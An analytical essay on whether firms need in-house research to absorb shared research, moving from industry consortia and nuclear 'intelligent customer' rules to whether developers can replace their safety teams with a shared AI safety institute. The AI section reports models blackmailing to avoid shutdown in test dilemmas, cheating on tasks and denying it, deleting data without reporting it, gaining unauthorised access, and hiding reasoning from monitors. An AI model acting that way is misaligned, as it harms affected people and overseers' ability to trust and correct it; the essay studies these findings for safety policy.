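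Arora and colleagues studied public science using politically driven changes in federal research budgets. They found that papers and companies' own innovation reinforced each other more near the technological frontier, whereas Griffith and colleagues found that R&D helped more far from it. The two results may be about different kinds of knowledge. An industry that is catching up mostly has to learn methods that already work elsewhere, while a new paper may be useful only to a firm working on the same problem.

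### Some research and more research

The studies disagree less if having some in-house research has a different effect from adding more. In Belgium, buying technology was associated with better results only in firms that had their own R&D. Hagedoorn and Wang describe a similar finding by Lokshin and colleagues that, among Dutch manufacturers, outside R&D raised productivity only in firms with enough R&D of their own. Ceccagnoli and colleagues cite a study of Taiwanese electronics firms in which buying technology helped only those with in-house R&D.

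Substitution between in-house and outside R&D appears more often when firms that already do R&D put more of it into research, as in Spain, especially where patents give little protection. It may also be more common in low-technology industries. A 1996 study by Audretsch and colleagues, which Hagedoorn and Wang cite, found that the two were substitutes there but not in high-technology industries.

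Hagedoorn and Wang found that in-house and outside research were substitutes for drug companies with lower research budgets and complements for those with higher ones. A low budget in their sample could still be several hundred million dollars a year. The amount of research a firm needs before it can use outside work probably varies widely between industries.

A battery maker's first few million dollars of in-house research will most likely make the common laboratory's reports more valuable to it, with later spending adding less and less to their value. At some point the firm's chemists may start to duplicate the work in the reports. This should happen sooner in a consortium than in most of the firms studied here, because the members work on the same electrolytes as the common laboratory. None of the studies shows whether duplication would start at $3 million or $13 million of in-house spending.

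### What would decide the question

A researcher could combine two sources of change that Arora and colleagues used separately, state tax credits that affect in-house research and congressional politics that affect university research. Suppose an increase in university research raises patents by 4% at firms with ordinary tax credits. If it raises them by 7% at similar firms with generous credits, in-house research probably makes outside research more useful. If it raises them by only 2% at those firms, the two are probably substitutes. Because the firms start out similar, it would matter little whether the researcher measured the increase as a percentage or as a number of patents.

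A tax credit only makes a laboratory somewhat larger, though, so this would show the effect of raising a firm's research spending from $12 million to $15 million, not the effect of having no laboratory. A government that pays for a consortium of small firms could randomly assign them to the four groups by holding one lottery for grants to do in-house research and another for early access to the common laboratory's results. The experiment would need many firms, because detecting an interaction takes about four times as large a sample as detecting a direct effect of the same size. The government would also have to check that firms used the grants to add to their own research spending rather than replace it.

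Few firms would volunteer to give up research entirely, so evidence on the effects would have to come from firms that closed their laboratories for unrelated reasons. Some consortium members must have done this, for example because a parent company lost money in another business. If they kept their right to the consortium's results, a researcher could check whether they used fewer later findings than similar members that kept their laboratories. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that the closures would do little harm at first, while the former researchers' knowledge was still fresh and some of them still worked at the firm. The gap between the two groups should then widen every year as the field moved on. If it stayed small after five or ten years, the firms had probably been paying for in-house research they didn't need in order to use the consortium's findings.

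## What in-house research did for users of shared laboratories

Hardly anyone has compared consortium members that had their own laboratories with members that didn't. SEMATECH was the most prominent consortium in the United States, yet *SEMATECH Revisited* counts only three studies of it with any claim to rigour. Most of the other evidence comes from records of who used shared laboratories, interviews with participants in joint research, and the rules that nuclear regulators set for power companies. It gives some idea of what a firm's own research did for it, but doesn't isolate that effect.

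### Contract laboratories before 1940

In 1916 John J. Carty, an executive of the Bell telephone company, suggested that manufacturers too small to afford a laboratory should take their problems to independent laboratories. With enough clients, he thought, these could eventually give small firms what the largest companies had. Unlike a consortium's laboratory, a contract laboratory works for one client at a time, but in both cases outside scientists do the research and the firm has to make use of it.

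Mowery (1983), in *The relationship between intrafirm and contractual forms of industrial research*, studied these laboratories in American manufacturing from 1900 to 1940. Mowery (1995), in *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D*, summarises the findings. Contract laboratories mostly did fairly simple work, such as analysing materials, and tended to avoid open-ended research. The table shows how many of their clients had their own laboratories between 1930 and 1940.

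| Contract laboratory | All clients | Clients with more complex projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battelle Institute | 43.6% | 47% |
| Mellon Institute | 51.8% | – |
| Arthur D. Little | 22.8% | 69.6% |

Firms with laboratories were much more common among these clients than among manufacturers in general. Mowery concludes that firms without laboratories were less likely to have access to the full range of contract research and were at a disadvantage in getting even the simple services.

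His explanation is that a client needs expertise to choose a contractor, describe a problem the contractor can solve, judge the work and apply the answer. A battery maker with no chemists could pay someone to find out what is in a rival's electrolyte, but it would have more trouble commissioning a study of why its own electrolyte decays, because it wouldn't know which measurements to supply or which explanations it had already ruled out.

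The figures are weaker evidence than they first appear. More than three quarters of Arthur D. Little's clients had no laboratory, so many firms found some use for contract research without one. At Battelle, the share of clients with laboratories was hardly any higher for complex projects, and neither institute had many such projects. Firms with laboratories were probably also larger and more interested in research, and might have bought more of it even if their own scientists were no help. The figures also don't show how clients used the results.

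Contract laboratories employed 15.2% of industry's research scientists in 1921 and only 6.9% in 1946. Mowery's figures imply that their staff grew about sevenfold, while in-house research staff grew almost seventeenfold. If outside research had been replacing in-house research, the share should have risen. But Mowery gives two reasons for the growth of in-house research that have little to do with absorption. Much of the knowledge behind a new product comes from the firm's own factories and sales staff, and is hard to pass on to an outsider. Contracts for research with unpredictable outcomes are also hard to write, especially when only one or two laboratories could do the work and might demand more money halfway through.

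### Why results stalled at MCC

Ten American computer and chip companies, including Motorola and Digital Equipment, founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982 to keep up with Japan. Each paid $500,000 to join, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. In its first decade MCC spent $500 million of its members' money, according to the blog Nintil, which draws on a 1994 book by Gibson and Rogers. It published more than 2,400 technical reports, received 117 patents, and licensed 182 technologies to companies and universities.

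That is about 13 reports for each licensed technology. A member could learn from a report without taking a licence, so reports that led to no licence may still have been useful. However, MCC had planned projects lasting six to ten years, and in 1992 the National Academies reported that some members were worried about how little of the work they could sell.

According to the same report, MCC's results seem to have been harder to transfer because MCC hired so many of its researchers from outside the member companies. A researcher on loan from Motorola returns there understanding the work and knowing which colleague might want it. Someone hired from a university has no colleagues at Motorola and may never have seen the product the research is supposed to improve.

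*R&D consortia and technology transfer* (Gibson, Smilor and Avery, 1989) describes differences in values between consortia and their member companies, and discusses a "parallel-processing" approach to transfer as an alternative to the established models. *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments* (Smilor and Gibson, 1991) uses interviews, archives and a survey at MCC to identify four things that affect transfer: communication, distance, motivation and equivocality, which is roughly how open to interpretation the technology is.

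Only equivocality is close to what Cohen and Levinthal mean by the difficulty of learning. A member's own researchers could help it interpret an ambiguous result, but they couldn't make a product manager want to use it. MCC's founders were electronics companies with their own technical staff, so a lack of expertise probably wasn't the main reason results stalled. The case suggests that having researchers is not enough, but it offers little evidence of how a member without any would have done.

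MCC later put more effort into short-term projects, small improvements and getting early results to members. This fits the shift towards short-term work that Cohen and Levinthal noted in joint ventures.

SEMATECH relied much more on borrowed staff than MCC did. In March 1991 its members had lent it about two thirds of its 335 professional and technical employees, and the National Academies thought these people might be its most important asset in transferring technology. The comparison with MCC suggests that borrowed staff helped members use the results, but SEMATECH also worked on manufacturing problems that its members already faced, which would have made the results easier to use anyway.

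Even SEMATECH had trouble transferring technology to its members. It gave up on developing a complete process of its own, partly because members were reluctant to share and partly because their factories varied so much in quality that many could not have used the most sophisticated methods. A member with a poor factory would have gained little from hiring more researchers. SEMATECH moved most of its effort to improving the machines that suppliers sold to members.

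Nintil describes a study by Majewski in which only 15% of the American consortia sampled let scientists and engineers move between members' facilities. Companies with good researchers of their own may not need such exchanges, or they may not want competitors' engineers in their buildings.

### University centres and carmakers

Mowery's *Collaborative R&D*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of American experience up to the 1990s, states most directly that participants had to duplicate some of the shared research in-house before they could absorb and apply the results. It draws this conclusion for industry consortia, research centres that universities run with companies, and companies' joint projects with federal laboratories.

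Firms could build the expertise to use a shared laboratory's research by running parallel research of their own or by rotating staff through the laboratory. Small firms often couldn't afford either, so they were likely to get less out of the same research.

This agrees closely with Cohen and Levinthal, but it is one expert's summary and gives no figures comparing members that did parallel research with members that didn't. According to the review, hardly anyone had evaluated these programmes. The review also isn't independent of the work on contract laboratories, since Mowery did both.

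The United States gained more than 500 university–industry centres in the 1980s. According to the review, firms in some fields, such as semiconductors and chemical engineering, cared less about owning a centre's inventions than about following new science and hiring good graduates. A graduate who has worked on a centre's project brings knowledge of the results to the firm, so hiring one could replace some parallel research.

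The laboratory's knowledge matters as well as the user's. Mowery and his colleagues studied a small sample of joint projects between companies and a federal nuclear weapons laboratory. Projects far from the laboratory's traditional work were harder and often less successful, partly because many of its staff knew little about what commercial users needed. More research by the companies would have been an expensive way to fix that.

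For *Determinants of Success in ATP-Funded R&D Joint Ventures*, Dyer and Powell (2001) interviewed participants in 18 joint ventures on car manufacturing. The Advanced Technology Program, a US government scheme for risky industrial research, paid nearly half their costs. The ventures had between 2 and 21 members, including carmakers, suppliers and universities.

Participants most often mentioned whether the same people stayed on the project. Almost everyone described turnover as a problem or a potential one, but it didn't come up where the lead organisations had large, established research groups. One participant from a small company said that General Electric had so many PhDs that nobody noticed when some left the project, but that losing people like that at the small company "would have killed it".

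This is evidence that a large research group helps a firm take part in joint research. It is weaker evidence that such a group helps the firm absorb other members' research, because these ventures divided the work among their members instead of giving it to a common laboratory. General Electric's other scientists could take over the company's own share of the work, but that is different from understanding another member's work.

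In-house research could also stop a firm from using joint results. One venture developed a product that only carmakers could use, but the carmakers in the venture refused to buy it because their own engineers assured them that an alternative was on its way. Dyer and Powell don't report how the alternative turned out, so it is unclear whether the engineers' expertise saved the carmakers from a bad purchase or whether this was a case of "not invented here".

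Some misunderstandings had nothing to do with a lack of research. One company was worried about moisture, and its partner had assured it that this would not be a problem. When staff from each spent time at the other's site, they discovered that the partner considered an hour a long time to keep moisture out, while the company was thinking of a week.

Dyer and Powell also asked participants how much, with hindsight, their organisations would have paid to take part. The answers differed widely even within one venture, and some said they wouldn't have paid a dollar. If Dyer and Powell had compared these answers with how much research each member did in the venture's field, they would have come close to a real test. They present the study as a first step. In a condensed version, *Perspectives on the Determinants of Success in ATP-sponsored R&D Joint Ventures*, they call the results suggestive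 rather than conclusive.

### Other reasons to keep a laboratory

A firm might keep a laboratory while belonging to a consortium even if it could absorb every result without one. These are the main possibilities:

| Reason | What the laboratory would study | When the firm could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption | The consortium's topics | Results arrive ready to use |
| Secrecy | Topics that members keep out of the consortium | Rivals could not profit from the findings |
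| The firm's own problems | Its particular factories and products | It uses the same equipment and designs as everyone else |
| Insurance | The consortium's topics, perhaps by another method | It can rely on the consortium to succeed |

All of them appear in the cases above. Secrecy affected the carmakers' ventures, where one participant avoided bringing colleagues who talked too much. Mowery's point about knowledge from factories and sales staff concerns problems particular to the firm. The carmakers' alternative product served as insurance, whether or not they planned it that way. MCC's members also had reason to want insurance, because a company that gave up its own long-term research in 1982 would have seen MCC turn towards shorter projects within a decade.

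Only absorption and insurance explain why a firm would study the same questions as the consortium, and they are hard to tell apart while the consortium is running. Following members' research in the field for a few years after a consortium closes would help to separate them. A firm that kept chemists to understand the consortium's reports should then need them less, while one that kept them as insurance should need them more.

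Mowery cites a 1963 survey in which Japanese manufacturers spent an average of one third of their R&D budgets on modifying and adopting foreign technology. At that rate, the battery maker would spend $5 million of its $15 million on using outside technology. But Japan was importing a great deal of technology at the time, and the figure includes fitting it to each firm's factories, so it probably overstates what a consortium member needs to spend on absorption alone.

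### Power companies and the intelligent customer

Electricity companies are a useful case because two of the other explanations largely do not apply to them. American utilities have pooled research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) since 1972, and by 1992 its budget had reached $700 million a year, according to Nintil. Most of them were regional monopolies in those years, so they had little reason to hide findings from each other or race to use them.

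*An evolving technology-transfer system in an R&D consortium*, by three members of EPRI's staff (Block, Beardsworth and Chan, 1990), lists eight issues that the institute had found critical in getting its results used. Two are making sure that members have the infrastructure to receive and process results, and integrating EPRI's research with the members' own. But EPRI could do much of the rest itself, for example by presenting results in a form members could easily understand and by choosing carefully who received what, so as not to overwhelm members.

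So EPRI's staff believed that members had to be equipped to receive its research, though a utility with good engineers might not need a research laboratory to do this. The list is based on long experience of one consortium, but it doesn't show that utilities that did more of their own research used more of EPRI's results.

In nuclear power, regulators have a say in how much expertise a company keeps. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every company licensed to run a nuclear site to be an "intelligent customer" for any work it commissions that could affect safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to know when work is needed, specify it, set standards for it, supervise it, review it and accept it. If contractors write the plant's safety case (the argument that the plant is safe), the company has to check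 their data and assumptions, understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it.

A company needs enough expertise to judge whether it can rely on shared research, but not enough to do the detailed analysis itself. Suppose a shared study finds that plants can inspect a certain type of weld every ten years instead of every five. A plant's engineers should be able to find out whether its welds use the same alloy, whether the corrosion experiments covered its operating temperatures, and what would happen if the conclusion were wrong.

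The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) takes a similar position in its safety standards, which many countries adopt in their own regulations. Its guide *The Operating Organization for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022) quotes the requirement that an organisation "shall itself retain the competence" to specify a product or service and then assess whether it meets the safety requirements. The guide includes research institutes among the outside organisations that may support a plant, so the principle covers their work as well as that of builders and maintenance firms.

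Human Factors 101's *The "Intelligent Customer"* suggests a tougher test of whether the company could do the work itself if the contractor disappeared. That ability would also protect the company against losing the contractor. ONR asks for less, but it expects companies to plan for the loss of contractors who would be hard to replace.

Under ONR's guidance, the experts don't all have to be employees. ONR considers direct employment generally the most secure arrangement, but it accepts "embedded" contractors who train and work under the company's procedures. A small consortium member might similarly borrow an expert instead of hiring one. But if the expert came from the shared laboratory, the member would be relying on that laboratory to judge its own work.

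To support its approach, ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems in building the Flamanville and Olkiluoto nuclear plants, to the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and to the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. None of these involved shared research, and a list of failures can't show how often companies with little expertise of their own use contractors safely. The rule is therefore better evidence of what experienced regulators consider prudent than of how much expertise a user needs.

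It also sets a different standard from the one a battery maker would choose. A battery maker that misjudges an electrolyte mostly loses its own money, so it can weigh the cost of another chemist against the sales it expects to gain. A nuclear accident harms people outside the company, which is a reason to require more in-house expertise than the company would pay for voluntarily.

The rule requires people who can challenge outside work, but it does not require them to do research. Whether they can keep that ability without doing research probably depends on how fast the field changes. Engineers at a reactor that runs for decades can learn a lot from training and from the plant itself. In a field where methods change within months, such as AI development, people may have to do similar research themselves to know which questions to ask.

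## Whether shared AI safety research can replace a developer's own safety team

Suppose four AI developers each spend $100 million a year on safety research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they don't, and much of their work overlaps. They could instead fund one shared safety institute, receive all its findings, and close their own safety teams. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, this would be a mistake, because after a few years nobody at the developers could do much with the findings.

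That inference needs three premises:

1. Outside safety results are hard for a developer to use.
2. Doing safety research in-house makes them easier to use.
3. Nothing cheaper would work as well.

If the first premise is false, a developer can benefit from the institute without having its own safety team. If only the third is false, the developer might need just a few good engineers and some AI agents.

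Cohen and Levinthal were writing about manufacturers. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post about why AI developers keep some safety findings to themselves, comes closer to applying their argument to AI. It offers, as speculation, a possible benefit of this secrecy: each developer has to build its own safety team, which would probably understand the work more deeply and might build it into products better. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) support the first premise in *Teaching Claude Why*, where they warn that Anthropic's training methods may work differently at other companies. The rest of the argument extends a theory about firms such as chip makers and drug companies to a field where nobody has tested it.

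### What a developer has to do with each kind of result

Some safety results are much easier to use than others. The table roughly ranks them by what a developer must do before a result makes its own models safer.

| Result | What the developer has to do | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident report | Check whether the same thing could happen, or already has, in its own systems | Low |
| Test set | Run it, or let someone else run it, and read the score | Low |
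| Training method | Find out whether its model has the same fault for the same reason, then make the data and retrain | Medium to high |
| Monitoring system | Adjust it to the model and the model's work, then measure what it misses | High |
| Interpretability tool | Refit it to the internal workings of its own model | High |
| Risk assessment | Supply its own evidence for every claim | High |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is a good example of an incident report. In four security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Any competent engineer can understand the main lesson, which is to check that a test environment is offline.

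It takes more work for a developer to find out whether its own models have done the same thing. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A developer needs access to its own records and a lot of computing power to do this, but it hardly needs a research programme.

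Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on safety benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether it simply learned to game them in training. An outside organisation can reduce this problem by keeping its test questions private. Its tests can then show the developer that the model cheats, but the developer still has to work out why.

Monitoring is becoming harder to share. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this text for signs of trouble can work on models from different companies. But Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic and others are worried about relying on this kind of monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's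 written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Developers can instead monitor a model by inspecting its internal activity, which is one use of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. A shared institute could publish the technique, but each developer would have to fit it to its own model, and probably refit it for new ones. If monitoring keeps moving in this direction, safety research will become harder for developers to absorb.

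Risk assessments are also specific to one company. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) depends on what particular models can do, how Anthropic trained them, and how it monitors their use inside the company. Another developer could quickly copy the outline, but it would still need evidence about its own models, training, and monitoring.

### How well a training method travels

Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on training methods. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on average across three such tests.

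| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples that include more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 1% |
| The same conversations, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

In the rewriting step, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. A developer that copied the general idea but skipped this step would have gained almost nothing, so the method would be hard to reproduce from a short summary. The full account is much easier to use, because Kutasov and colleagues published the main steps and many of the instructions they gave Claude. The best dataset had only about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), which is tiny for AI training.

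It is harder to know whether the method suits another company's model. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the misbehaviour: Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded it, other training had taught it, or the safety training had not covered this kind of situation. Their experiments supported the third. The safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while in the tests Claude was acting on its own with software tools.

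If a developer's model misbehaves because its training rewards cheating, the developer has a different problem, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would fix it. The developer would need to run similar experiments on its own model to find out which problem it has. Those experiments are safety research, so the need for them is good support for the second premise.

They also found that training Claude directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. A developer that looked only at the score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

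Lindsey is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Lindsey's point, like most of the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, is about whether training carries over from one situation to another, not from one company to another. A method that works in only a few situations could still work in those situations at every company.

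The methods carried over to new models within Anthropic, which has applied them to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements. Kutasov and colleagues say other companies may get different results because their base models respond differently or because undocumented details matter, and they call for other laboratories to repeat the work. For training methods, the first premise is therefore plausible, but it is supported by a sensible warning rather than a measurement of how much is lost when methods move between companies, which nobody has made.

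Ideas about what to study may spread more easily. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more immediate safety problems. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Cohen and Levinthal would expect ideas to spread easily between two groups of specialists. The case can't show how a developer without specialists would have responded to the same work.

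### Cheating rates and safety teams

If in-house safety teams matter, developers with good ones should have better-behaved models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, looks like a way to check this. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

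| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In a comparison of fraud by AI agents, the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both publish a lot of safety research. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Strong safety teams may explain the ranking, but the ranking alone doesn't show that they do.

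But Google's models are at both ends of the range. Gemini 4 Neon is about 55 percentage points from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only about 7 from the best OpenAI model. Both Google models come from the same company, with the same well-known safety researchers. The difference between them could come from their size, their age or the tasks Google used to train them. Safety researchers may have helped improve the newer model, but so may product engineers, since a model that cheats on its work annoys customers.

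The scores also don't show whether a developer has a low rate because its own team solved the problem or because it copied another company's solution. The ranking is useful for choosing a model, but it is very weak evidence about which developers need a safety team.

### Cheaper ways to use outside safety research

The third premise is weakest where a failure is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and then improved it using benchmark scores.

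The agents' best methods significantly reduced all the targeted failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

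The agents read outside research and turned it into a fix for a particular model, which is close to what a developer without a safety team would want. But someone had already decided what counted as deception and built a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because they could test fixes with a benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Agents can't work on that problem in the same way until someone finds a way to score it.

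Automation can also reduce the need for outside help. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme did together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached the goal in October with an automated system. In this case a developer's own team built a substitute for outside work, but a shared institute could perhaps offer such a system to developers that could never have built it.

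### Understanding a problem and acting on it

A developer might understand a safety result and still not use it, because the fix would delay a release or make the model more expensive to run. In Zahra and George's terms, the developer would have potential capacity but little realised capacity.

This is a serious objection to judging a company by the size of its safety team. But a developer with nobody who understands the problem can't make an informed decision to accept the tradeoff. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety, after AI agents misbehaved. Those decisions presumably depended on employees who could explain what had gone wrong, though public pressure may have mattered more.

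Outside evaluators may also find problems that a developer's own staff miss or would prefer not to emphasise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which is not part of any of the developers, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not acknowledge it when asked.

The following October, the evaluation group METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They had less confidence in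 Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

That criticism is useful, and a company's own staff would find it awkward to publish. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They would have had much less to criticise if people at Anthropic had not investigated its models and written up the evidence.

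Anthropic's search for security incidents is another example of outside evaluators and internal staff making each other more useful. While collecting material to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. METR gave the company a reason to look again, and its own staff knew where the records were.

Evaluators are limited when they depend on a company's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it didn't ask for any redactions. It used that right on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and saying that the information could speed up other AI developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check. These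 are reasons to want stronger outside evaluators, but they don't show that a developer could rely on evaluators alone.

### What developers hold back

The plan for a shared institute depends on developers sharing their findings, but they already keep some safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research relevant to extreme risks was published. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work that focused more on practical problems such as hate speech and abuse than on extreme risks.

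Anthropic researchers told the post's author that they were generally free to publish but weighed the benefits against the effort. Lack of time may explain much of the unpublished work. Other reasons are more worrying. A company might hide a safety method because it is too expensive to use and outsiders would ask why the company wasn't using it. It might also keep secret a method that makes its products more reliable, such as a good way to stop models cheating.

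Something similar seems to happen among self-driving car companies. A 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, described in *On closed-door AI safety research*, found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee complained about how many cars drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data.

Even if shared results are easy to absorb, a developer has a reason to keep its own safety team, because developers may keep their most valuable results secret from the institute. SEMATECH's members were similarly secretive about their manufacturing processes. A safety team may also help a developer learn what others haven't published. A former OpenAI employee told the post's author that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally". A company without safety researchers would have few people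 in those conversations.

In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new abilities. Judging by public information, the agreement doesn't seem to cover methods for fixing these problems. If so, it mostly covers information that developers can absorb easily. Even full sharing of methods would have a limited effect if the methods were hard to use. In Leahy and Neary's model, the effective spillover then stays low however much firms share.

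### Splitting a safety budget

Money for shared research might replace in-house work instead of adding to it. The formula used earlier for the battery makers shows when this would matter. Each of the four developers has $100 million to divide between its own team and the institute. It can use all of its own research and a share x/(x + s) of the institute's, where x is its in-house spending and s is the in-house spending at which it can use half of the institute's results. Let s be $50 million for results that are hard to absorb and $5 million for results that are easy to absorb.

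| Own team | Paid to institute | Institute's total budget | Usable research, hard to absorb | Usable research, easy to absorb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100m | $0 | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| $50m | $50m | $200m | $150m | $232m |
| $20m | $80m | $320m | $111m | $276m |
| $0 | $100m | $400m | $0 | $0 |

In this example, developers do poorly if they pool none or all of their money. They should pool about half if results are hard to use and about four fifths if results are easy to use. The bottom row understates the value of incident reports, which a company with no safety researchers could still use. The table also leaves out duplicated work, so it probably understates the benefit of pooling.

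Crowding out can leave a developer worse off if the institute's results are hard to use. Suppose a government gives the institute $200 million, and a developer that was spending $100 million on its own team cuts that to $20 million in response. The developer can then use $77 million of research in total, down from $100 million before the government spent anything. If it had kept spending $100 million on its team, it could have used $233 million.

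A safety team may also help a company absorb research on making AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and later helped make chatbots commercially successful. Someone who understands why a model cheats on its training tasks can probably also help make it better at them.

This makes it more likely that developers will keep some safety researchers without being told to. But a rule that forced every developer to hire more of them might also speed up the development of more dangerous systems. Hiring people to investigate incidents or test safeguards probably carries less of this risk than hiring people to develop training methods. The possible gain in capabilities is a poor reason for a developer to close its safety team, since the developer could hire the same people to work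 on capabilities anyway.

### Arrangements between the extremes

The institute could lend its staff to developers to help fit a method to a particular model. Outside evaluators already do something similar. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees.

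However, an expert who helps a developer with safety work should not also check that work. Someone who has spent three months installing a monitoring system at a developer is the wrong person to judge whether it works. A small developer might need one borrowed expert to help and another to inspect the result.

Shared tools and a shared vocabulary would also make results easier to absorb. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a research agenda written by people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, smaller safety organisations and several universities. Researchers who agree on what the problems are should find it easier to use each other's solutions.

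A fault in a shared tool can affect all its users at once. All four incidents that Anthropic described happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A developer that buys its safety tests still needs someone who can check whether they do what the supplier promised.

A regulator could therefore require AI developers to keep a minimum of in-house safety expertise, as Britain's nuclear regulator does for nuclear operators with its "intelligent customer" rule. The justification is the same as for nuclear power, because much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would also fall on people outside the company.

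The minimum requirement for a developer's own safety team should probably depend on what the team can do rather than its size. A regulator could ask the developer to reproduce a published safety result on its own model, find a fault that an evaluator had planted in a test, and explain which of its safeguards would fail if its models stopped writing out their reasoning. A team of eight with good AI agents might manage this even if a team of 80 that mostly wrote policy documents could not.

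A shared institute could replace most of each developer's own work on tests and incident reports. It could replace less of the work on training methods and monitoring, at least for now, because a developer has to investigate its own model before it knows what to borrow. Developers could reasonably pool much of their work on tests and incident reports while each keeps a research team for training methods and monitoring. A company that only adapts someone else's finished model might need a much smaller team, provided the original developer does this research and supports its customers.

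### How to find out

The best test would track how quickly developers with large and small safety teams adopt published methods. That requires staff numbers, which are much harder to find than research papers. At the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts from its alignment team, 39 from the team that stress-tests its models and 35 from its interpretability team, but not how many people worked on them. Counting posts would make a company with 200 safety researchers that publishes little look weaker than one with 50 that publishes more. An evaluator with access to several companies could collect staff numbers in confidence.

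For each method, the evaluator could record when a developer first tried it, when the developer began using it in released models, and whether it improved the score on a private test. The evaluator needs both dates because a developer might test a method carefully and reject it for good reasons. The evaluator should also leave out developers that had already invented the method.

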